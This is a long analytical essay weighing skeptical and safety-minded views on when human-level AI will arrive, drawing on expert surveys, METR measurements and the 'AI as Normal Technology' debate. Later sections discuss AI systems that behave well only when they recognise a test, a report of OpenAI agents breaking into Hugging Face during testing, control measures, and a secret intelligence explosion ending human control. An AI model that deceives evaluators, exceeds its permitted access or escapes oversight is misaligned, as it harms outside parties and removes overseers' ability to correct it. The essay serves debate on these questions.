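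Armstrong and Sotala had expected poor results. Experts tend to judge well when they face the same task repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right, and nobody who predicts human-level AI has either advantage. The study did contradict the claim that predictors expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that could be checked fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

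On Robohub, Brooks fairly summarized the study as "no one knows, they just guess", but that also counts against his own estimate of "centuries". Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should be far less certain about *any* date for AI.

### What not knowing implies about dates

Suppose that in 2014 somebody really had no idea whether human-level AI would take nearer ten years or nearer a thousand. They might express this by giving each tenfold stretch of time the same probability, so that a wait of 10 to 100 years gets 50 per cent and a wait of 100 to 1,000 years gets the other 50. The chance that AI arrives within *t* years is then

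P(*t*) = ½ × log₁₀(*t* / 10), for *t* between 10 and 1,000

This comes to 24 per cent for 30 years, 50 per cent for 100 years, and 65 per cent for 200 years. Someone who knows this little should think there is about a one-in-four chance of human-level AI by 2044.

There are other ways to represent ignorance about timing. Someone who thought human-level AI equally likely to arrive in each of the next thousand years would put only 3 per cent on the first thirty years and 80 per cent on a wait of more than two centuries. But the 80 per cent follows entirely from the choice of a thousand-year window, since 80 per cent of those years are more than two centuries away, and that choice needs a defence.

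Being confident that human-level AI is centuries away requires knowing a lot. Someone who assumes the same chance of success every year can be 95 per cent sure of waiting at least 200 years only if that chance is below about 1 in 3,900. It's hard to see how Brooks could know that about a time scale he called completely open.

Not knowing when human-level AI will arrive is no reason to expect it early either. The first spread still leaves an even chance that it takes more than a century. But the difficulty of predicting the next few decades is not a reason to treat them as safe.

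People who expect AI soon can also state their views as probabilities by date. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25 per cent chance by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045 for AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. The remaining 25 per cent partly covers the possibility that the blogger is "fundamentally wrong about everything". A skeptic could give much lower probabilities for the early dates, and other people could then argue about those numbers.

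### Mistakes in the study Brooks relied on

The study's best-known finding, that experts predict AI no differently from anyone else, rests on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data contain no column separating experts from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column recording how each person had reached a date. In that column, "expert authority" seems to mean that the prediction rested on expert intuition without further argument, so an AI researcher who gave reasons counted as a non-expert. Several people, including Rodney Brooks, appear on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

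Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the predictors' occupations, and this time the groups differed. Among predictions by people who worked specifically on AGI, 54 per cent placed human-level AI 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent among other AI researchers. Half of the predictions by people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists placed it more than 75 years ahead. The groups were small, so the exact percentages mean little.

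The comparison with failed predictions has a different flaw. A prediction from 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if it named a year before 2012, whereas a prediction of AI in 2300 cannot fail for a very long time. The failures in any such collection are therefore disproportionately the short predictions. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* works through this bias and concludes that the resemblance between failed and recent predictions does not show that recent ones are equally bad. (AI Impacts, where Grace works, is a research project on the timing and effects of advanced AI.)

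The same page also has some evidence against the popular story that AI researchers have always promised human-level machines within twenty years. The six public predictions in the database from before 1980 were all for less than thirty years ahead. But when Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, polled computer scientists in the early 1970s, the median answer from 63 of them was fifty years, or roughly 2022. That figure is crude, because Michie's form offered nothing between twenty and fifty years, but it suggests that the field as a whole was more cautious than the people who made public predictions. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* shows a similar difference in later decades, with surveys giving dates roughly a decade later than public statements by comparable people.

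"No one knows" is still a reasonable summary, but the record no longer supports the stronger claim that researchers know no more than the public. The record also gives a good reason to prefer surveys to collections of quotations.

### What researchers said before the recent boom

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They invited 549 people and 170 replied. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance of such a machine by 2022, a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075.

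The sample leaned towards enthusiasts. Of the 170 replies, 72 came from people at AGI conferences in Oxford that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. The group most likely to represent the field was the hundred most-cited AI researchers, but only 29 of them replied. Their median date for a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI was 2050, ten years later than the overall median.

A median also doesn't show how late the latest answers were. The mean answer for a 50 per cent chance was 2081, because some respondents chose dates many centuries away. Another 4 per cent said that the chance would never reach 50 per cent. Researchers who expected a wait of centuries were a small minority in this survey.

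Respondents were not especially good at guessing how AI would advance. When Müller and Bostrom asked which kinds of research might contribute most to human-level AI, 48 per cent chose cognitive science and 40 per cent chose artificial neural networks, which soon came to dominate the field. This is a reason to trust their dates less, but it doesn't indicate whether the dates are too early or too late.

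Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought that Bostrom had surveyed the wrong people. In March 2016 the AAAI sent a one-question poll on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, senior researchers honoured for sustained contributions to AI. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when it would be achieved. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 Fellows replied. None chose the next ten years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent more than 25 years, and 25 per cent never. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

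Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They said that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Müller and Bostrom had asked, and more than half of the respondents from the most-cited group put the chance that human-level machines would turn out badly or catastrophically at 15 per cent or more. Russell had answered Etzioni's poll with "more than 25 years" and was surprised to find his answer presented as evidence that he was not worried.

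They also denied that the two sets of dates conflicted, and the figures support this. The most-cited group gave 2050 as its median for machines that could do most professions, then an even chance of superintelligence within another thirty years. Most people with that view, if asked in 2016 when superintelligence would arrive, would choose "more than 25 years". Bostrom thought that the medians in his own survey put too *little* probability on late dates. Two other safety proponents said in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) that their own dates were later than those AI scientists tended to give.

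Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, said that they still differed on many details, and did not argue further.

A quarter of the senior researchers in the poll said that superintelligence would *never* arrive. This supports the skeptics better than Etzioni's use of the poll does, because "never" is a stronger claim than "centuries". The largest group's answer, "more than 25 years", doesn't favor either side, because it covers both 2045 and 2500.

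### Rutherford's moonshine

Dafoe and Russell's reply also uses the safety proponents' favourite example of a failed dismissal. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist of the time, called extracting energy from atoms "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits or transforms an atom, releasing more neutrons that do the same to other atoms. The first reactor ran in December 1942.

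One objection is that people choose such examples after the fact. Nobody collects the cases where an eminent scientist correctly dismissed an idea, so the story can't show how often confident dismissals fail. Skeptics also have their own examples, including the early predictions of human-level AI that failed. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety organisation that commissioned the database of predictions, listed Szilard in *How effectively can we plan for future decades* (2013) among the historical examples that seemed unlikely to help much with its questions about long-range planning.

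The example does illustrate a distinction Armstrong and Sotala draw between progress by "grind", which comes from steady work and money, and progress by insight, which needs an idea nobody has yet had. Project managers can forecast grind fairly well, but mathematicians seldom try to say when someone will prove a famous conjecture. Rutherford knew as much as anyone about the methods of 1933, but this did very little to help him foresee the idea Szilard was about to have. If human-level AI needs a new idea, as Ng thought, experts on current methods are in a similar position.

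### The AI Impacts surveys

Four surveys by AI Impacts best show how opinion has changed, because they put much the same questions to people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The surveys define high-level machine intelligence more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did, as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The medians below, as reported in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), are the years by which respondents gave such machines a 50 per cent chance of existing.

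| Year of survey | Responses | Year for a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

Researchers answered the last of these surveys in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. The first survey drew less on enthusiasts than Müller and Bostrom's had, as the blog Slate Star Codex pointed out when the results appeared, and its median forecast was two decades later than theirs.

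*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate study, found much the same expectations in 2019 as AI Impacts had found in 2016. The median forecast then moved twelve years earlier between the surveys of 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. Researchers who always placed human-level AI the same number of years away would not have produced these shifts. A skeptic might reply, correctly, that the latest forecast, 18 years, is back inside the range that Armstrong and Sotala found suspicious, but these researchers started at 45 years and reached 18 after watching the systems improve.

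The figures are less exact than they look. Each respondent gives three points, such as a 10 per cent chance by one year and a 50 per cent chance by another. Analysts fit a curve to each person's points and then combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that both steps involve judgement.

The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. In the latest round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and only about 10 per cent replied. People who expect quick progress are more likely to go into AI, a bias that AI Impacts (2015) thought could make experts' dates decades too early. More recently, staff at the companies that build frontier models have been publishing less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample, so the survey probably includes too few of them, which would make its dates too late.

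### Why tasks and occupations gave different dates

AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, and respondents gave much later dates. In the 2024 survey, the median year for a 50 per cent chance of this was 2098, 56 years after the median for tasks.

The later date for occupations is odd because an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. If respondents had a single consistent view, their date for occupations would be no later than their date for tasks. According to Portfolio, the researchers say the reason for the gap is unclear, though differences in definition and wording may explain part of it.

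One plausible explanation is that the two questions bring different things to mind. The word "task" suggests something well defined, such as translating a page or finding a bug. Someone who considers occupations may think of the physical work of a nurse lifting patients, the arguments with relatives, or a defendant who wants a human judge. That last concern is about whether people would accept a machine, which the question was not about. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists this sensitivity to wording among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys.

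A skeptic can accurately quote 2098 from the survey, and a safety proponent can accurately quote 2042. The gap should reduce anyone's confidence in both numbers. But even the later one means that the typical respondent saw an even chance of full automation within 74 years, which does not amount to "centuries".

### Later dates from a stricter question

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. It counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026, in which the median forecast was an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists.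 Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

Because of the condition, the two figures have to be multiplied, which gives roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050. The panel's date for an even chance must therefore be somewhat later. This forecast is the best recent evidence for long timelines, and it comes from people who had seen the models of early 2026, but it still puts a large probability on the next 25 years.

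Questions about what a panel will agree on are easy to misread. In the discussion of *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, readers objected that an earlier report presented 23 per cent as the chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. Experts had estimated that 23 per cent of the panel would *say* progress had been rapid. The institute corrected the wording.

A looser definition gives very early dates. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 researchers about systems that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside their original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22 per cent thought such AI already existed, 24 per cent expected it within two years, 19 per cent expected it in three to five, and 4 per cent considered it impossible. The sample is too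 small for the exact shares to mean much, but far more of these respondents thought such AI already existed than thought it impossible.

In the same poll, 52 per cent said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* puts the figure for superintelligence at 70 per cent. Yet about two-thirds of the sample thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 18 per cent must therefore have held both views, agreeing with Ng that the field lacks an essential idea but expecting someone to find it soon.

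### What the measurements show

Opinions about a machine that doesn't exist are weak evidence. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures what current systems can do. Its staff estimate how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then run AI models on the same tasks. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

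METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the time horizon of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about three and a half minutes, and that of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. In May 2026 METR added a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the long-run trend since 2019 is for the horizon to double about every seven months, while METR's January figures show it doubling every 89 days since 2024.

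Going from 16 hours to a working month of about 167 hours would take between three and four doublings, which is two years at the slower rate and ten months at the faster one.

METR gives reasons not to rely on such calculations. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, because its current tasks cannot properly test models that capable. In March 2026 it corrected its statistical model, which lowered its estimates of recent systems' horizons by up to 20 per cent. The tasks are mostly self-contained software and research engineering problems, while an ordinary job involves unclear instructions and colleagues who change their minds. The horizons are also based on a 50 per cent success rate, which would be too low for most jobs. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* adds that the models still handle much shorter tasks than professionals routinely do, so the figures show AI catching up with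 people rather than pulling ahead.

A broader measure shows slower progress. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from across the American labour market. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models' success rate rose from roughly 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 per cent by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the researchers expect models to complete most such tasks at a minimally acceptable quality by 2030, with success rates of 88 to 97 per cent. The study included only tasks that language models could attempt, so the result does not extend to physical work or whole jobs.

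None of these measurements shows when human-level AI will arrive. The trends might flatten next year, and the abilities that METR does not test might be the hardest. But the measurements make it harder to defend the view that human-level AI is centuries away, because progress would now have to slow drastically and stay slow for generations.

### Who has predicted well so far

People who expect rapid AI progress have often overestimated how much would happen in the short run. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review, finds that most of the forecasts about 2025 that it checked overestimated AI progress, although people who expect something dramatic are the most likely to publish a forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. Those who expected it later did very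 slightly better on questions about 2025, but the difference could be due to chance. These results are a reason for caution about the boldest current forecasts, including one from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the group's November 2026 update, which says in its title that an intelligence explosion now looks likely in 2027 "after all".

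Brooks's record is mixed. In an essay on why people mispredict AI, Brooks (2017) put AGI "far, far further away" than many pundits claimed. As evidence, he wrote that no program could understand one page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. Within a decade, language models were writing and repairing programs many times that length. In the same essay, he ridiculed a news story's claim that robots would cut the number of American grounds and maintenance workers from a million to 50,000 in 10 to 20 years. He pointed out that no robots were doing those jobs and that nobody had realistically demonstrated one that could. The early end of that range is 2027, and nothing suggests the claim will come true by then.

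On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks went further than most skeptics by publishing a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, which he has publicly scored every New Year's Day since. Many of them give the earliest date he thought something could happen. He predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a chatbot that could keep track of a long conversation without lapsing into obvious patterns before 2023. ChatGPT appeared a month before that date, so he was close, whether or not it fully met his description. His dates for generally available dexterous robot hands (no earlier than 2030) and for a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog (no earlier than 2048) still look sensible.

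Brooks deserves credit for keeping this list, which is a good way to test other people's hype. But it is a poor test of the claim that human-level AI is centuries away, because his most pessimistic category, "not in my lifetime", only means not before 2050. He put a robot that understands people as well as a six-year-old does in that category.

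## The argument that effects will be slow even if AI is capable

A skeptic can accept every measurement of AI's progress and still expect AI to change the world slowly. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student there, made the best-known case for this in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change most of life. They think AI may eventually automate most cognitive tasks, but that most of the delay comes after somebody has built a capable system.

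### From a capable model to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages: inventing new AI methods, such as language models; turning them into products; and adoption, in which people and firms start to use the products and then slowly reorganise themselves around them. Each stage has its own speed limits.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if methods improve arbitrarily fast, so the limits on invention matter least to their argument. They still doubt that methods will improve that fast, because AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas and neglected neural networks for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analyzed over a billion citations and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers.

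Building products is slower when mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through a feedback loop, in which better software let them drive in more places and collect better data. But that took more than two decades, because companies could not safely put unfinished cars on every road. Many office jobs have a milder version of the same problem. Much of what a firm knows is not written down, so an AI system may have to learn it on the job, one firm at a time. Test scores are a poor measure of how well a system would do such jobs. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, while lawyers also have to draft filings that have no single right answer.

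Electricity is the main example of slow adoption. It did little for productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Safety concerns also slow adoption. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool was partly detecting what the doctor already suspected. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to be slow about buying similar tools.

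This argument assumes that AI will spread as earlier technologies did, and Narayanan and Kapoor openly start from that assumption unless specific evidence shows otherwise. Fisher and Severini's view that the dispute is about the history of technology fits this argument much better than it fits Brooks's. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies.

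AI's effects may also be slow if it has to learn each job separately. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan says that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, asks whether it could instead learn where data is easy to collect and transfer the skill. This has already happened with translation, where a general language model replaced years of specialised work. They therefore disagree about how many jobs AI can learn this way and how many, like driving, it has to learn in the real setting.

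### How it differs from the position of 2014

Unlike Brooks and Ng, who thought human-level AI was far off, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely. Many readers became more sympathetic to their essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, but *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) called this a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor had never predicted that capabilities would stall, and they said that a breakthrough the next day should not count against their argument either. They also reject the label "AI skeptics".

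Their view still depends on timing more than this suggests. In November 2025, they and three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, published a joint statement in Asterisk called *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Both sides agreed that if such systems were developed and deployed within a decade, "things would not be normal at all".

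The normal picture of automation relies on people moving to new work when machines take over the old. But strong AGI would, by definition, also be better than people at moving to the new work.

Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this problem by denying that anyone could develop strong AGI in a laboratory. They think it would have to learn from the real world, at the pace the real world allows, and they expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. This is a distance claim after all. It is much easier to defend than Brooks's because it concerns a more demanding target than most definitions of human-level AI and is about decades rather than centuries. But evidence that strong AGI is near would count heavily against it. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

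### Why they expect people to stay in control

Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence a confused idea, because people become more capable as their tools improve. They therefore compare AI with people using AI. In chess, fast calculation matters so much that a human partner adds almost nothing, but they expect few important tasks to be like that. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

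The prediction about persuasion is hard to test. They give little weight to experiments in which AI talks people into giving £20 to charity, because people often do that anyway, and researchers can hardly run experiments in which it talks people into serious harm.

If AI has no overwhelming advantage over people with good tools, controlling it looks like an ordinary engineering problem. Firms can audit a system before using it, monitor it afterwards, limit its access to what its task requires, and install automatic cut-offs like those stock markets introduced after the "flash crash" of 2010. None of these measures requires a person to approve every action. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems exactly what to do and checking that they do it.

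They expect firms to do this mostly because carelessness loses money. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that social media went differently, because nobody could easily trace the harm to a product.

They also doubt that anyone would trust a system with badly specified goals with anything important. If a robot asked to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would switch it off and its maker would redesign it long before it was given important work. This is a decent answer to Russell's examples, because it does not require designers to specify goals perfectly the first time.

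It works less well for a system that behaves properly only because it recognises a test. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to catch it. Yet in the Asterisk statement they agreed that AI systems will continue to be misaligned (acting against what people intend), often in ways that evaluations miss. If so, good behaviour in minor jobs is much weaker evidence than the paperclip example requires. The statement's answer is that nobody should give an AI system enough power to cause a catastrophe, which relies on every owner being careful.

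Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, objects to putting risks in this category and then giving them low priority. The asteroid example seems to support AI Futures more, since a 2 per cent chance of impact was an excellent reason to keep measuring. But Narayanan and Kapoor also want more research on AI risks, so the disagreement is about what governments should do before the results are in.

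### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor's main policy is resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. In phishing, for example, a criminal sends a convincing email to steal a password. An AI model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for sales or theft. They would therefore put most of the effort into email filters, safer browsers and staff training, which also work against human fraudsters. They would screen orders for synthetic biology and track dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks.

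They oppose limiting who can get powerful AI, which they call nonproliferation. Examples include requiring licences to build it and banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They argue that such limits would fail because the methods are widely known and the cost of training a model to a given level of ability keeps falling. In their May 2026 essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the most capable ones. A country that relied on these limits would have few other defences when they failed.

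Kapoor and Narayanan also think that precaution can do harm even while it works. It would leave AI in the hands of fewer companies, and a flaw in one model would then affect every product built on it. Fewer outside researchers would have the deep access that safety work needs. Restrictions could also take AI tools from defenders while determined attackers trained their own models. Programs that search software for security flaws have outperformed people for years, and Kapoor and Narayanan point out that these programs were freely available and became core tools of defence. The American government once tried to restrict encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some, but encryption later made online banking possible.

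Some safety proponents justify restrictions by multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by how bad it would be. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody has a sound basis for the probability, since there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. Forecasters' estimates often differ by factors of ten or more, which is a good reason to distrust any exact figure. But a government that leaves AI unrestricted is also acting on an implicit guess about the risk.

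They still support regulation such as transparency rules, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, notes that their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

They concede that some of the measures they favor for building resilience, such as releasing open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control, and that the American government has so far done little of the work resilience requires. They also accept that short restrictions can give defenders time to prepare. A few extra months would greatly help a hospital that used them to repair its software, for example. The choice between restriction and resilience is therefore less stark than their essays suggest.

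### What the adoption figures show

Generative AI reached users faster than personal computers did, but most of them used it little. A study that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss found that 40 per cent of American adults had used it by August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached only 20 per cent after three years. But trying a chatbot costs far less than buying a computer, and generative AI accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's guide, hardly anyone was using the more capable "thinking" models nearly a year after their release, until GPT-5 began switching to one automatically.

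Business use has grown more steadily. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question, according to August 2026 articles by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37 per cent. This looks rather like the early decades of electricity, although the share doesn't measure how large the effect was.

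The wider economy also looked ordinary in the spring of 2026. The journalist Derek Thompson discussed the pair's argument in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), and their reply summarises the evidence that persuaded him about jobs. American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

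These figures are evidence against predictions of mass unemployment by 2026. They do much less to settle the disagreement with *AI 2027*. Both sides agreed in the joint statement that AI will spread fairly gradually until strong AGI exists, so both would have predicted roughly what the surveys found.

### AI doing AI research

AI laboratories are a better test because the company that develops a model also builds the tools around it and uses them. It does not have to persuade a hospital to adopt them or wait for a regulator to approve them.

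The laboratories' own figures show very fast change. Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the company's merged code in May 2026. It also reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent six months earlier. These figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

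Narayanan wrote in a Substack note responding to Anthropic's chart that many software teams already have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. The chart's highest level of automation was still at zero. He expects people to be needed even if AI did every task that people can specify, because the work between tasks is hard to define but essential.

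His own group's evidence supports him for now. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an August 2026 essay, describes two case studies in which agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. Narayanan accepts that AI may overcome these limitations soon. In May, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues had acknowledged growing evidence that agents can work almost unaided on some tasks for very long periods.

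In November 2026 METR published an outside assessment that Anthropic had commissioned. METR mainly found that, as of October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI's help with code.

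METR called that estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic removed the most useful evidence from the public version, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Some critics thought growing spending on computing power explained the progress better. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to want its progress to look fast. "Well-specified tasks" are also the kind that Narayanan expects AI to master first.

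Twice the speed is also a long way from an intelligence explosion. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), estimated in September that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the simplest model of such a loop, each improvement leads to another that is *r* times as large, so an initial gain of 1 grows to a total of

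1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

as long as *r* is below 1. If Naam's estimate means that *r* is between 0.1 and 0.2, the loop adds only 11 to 25 per cent to the original gain before it dies out. Naam says that he could easily be wrong and that better data is needed. The total also grows very quickly as *r* approaches 1, so a modest error would matter much more at 0.8 than at 0.2.

### Harm that does not wait for adoption

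Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. The main reply is that some dangerous uses need hardly any deployment. For example, a criminal trying to break into a bank's computers with AI does not have to retrain a workforce first.

The pair accept this about misuse, writing in May 2026 that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their optimism about misuse rests instead on the claim that AI can help defenders at least as much as attackers. They admit that attackers have had the advantage before, as when 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites in the early years of the internet. They also expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk.

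Slow adoption protects people from sudden unemployment, but it could also leave them more exposed to attacks that use AI. A hospital that takes five years to adopt new software will also take five years to adopt new defences, while an attacker can use a model on the day it is released.

An AI system may also do harm that nobody asked for. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, before any customer could adopt them. This makes it hard to argue that the risks begin with deployment, unless "deployment" includes a company's own tests. The pair's advice to limit what AI systems can access would still have helped, but developers would have to follow it from the start of testing.

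A laboratory could also use AI to build much more capable AI before outsiders knew about it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better designs cannot remove limits outside the system, such as missing real-world data or the need for people's permission. Their answer is more convincing for running a hospital than for writing software or attacking a network, where a system can get most of the feedback it needs from computers.

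Nevertheless, they agreed in the joint statement that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one. Narayanan wrote in his 2026 note that the need for people in AI research is good because it keeps them in control, and that a fully closed loop of self-improvement could end that control. He suggested that such a loop would be a better target for regulation than thresholds based on computing power, though he said no laboratory is close to building one.

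## Whether it is too early for safety research to be useful

Andrew Ng told Splinter in February 2015 that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said that in a few hundred years people might have colonised Mars and be dying of its pollution, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now". He said evil AI was also "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that".

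Ng claims that the problem is remote and that nobody can usefully work on it yet, and he presents the second claim as a result of the first. The second does not follow, because work can be worth doing long before its results are needed, as when foresters plant oaks that nobody will fell for a century.

In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, an online discussion of the interview ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI), one participant noted that Ng saw no fruitful open problem, and that this objection was separate from his view of how soon AI would come. Another had looked into the subject and thought Ng was right that nobody knew how to work on it productively, at least in the ordinary sense of "productively".

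Ng repeated the Mars comparison at a conference and added that he didn't object to people starting committees on the subject, "but I don't want to be on it" (Higginbotham 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*).

### What carries over from Mars

Working on Martian overpopulation would be silly for several reasons besides how far off the problem is. Nobody lives on Mars, and several other things have to happen before it could become crowded. Overpopulation would also build up slowly enough for the colonists to see it coming, and they could respond in familiar ways, such as building more housing or telling people on Earth not to move there.

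AI differs on most of these points. Large companies were already trying to build more capable systems in 2015, and nobody had a familiar remedy for a machine that skillfully pursues the wrong goal. People disagree about whether the danger would build up slowly. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about gradual adoption, people will have time to notice problems and fix them, much as the colonists would.

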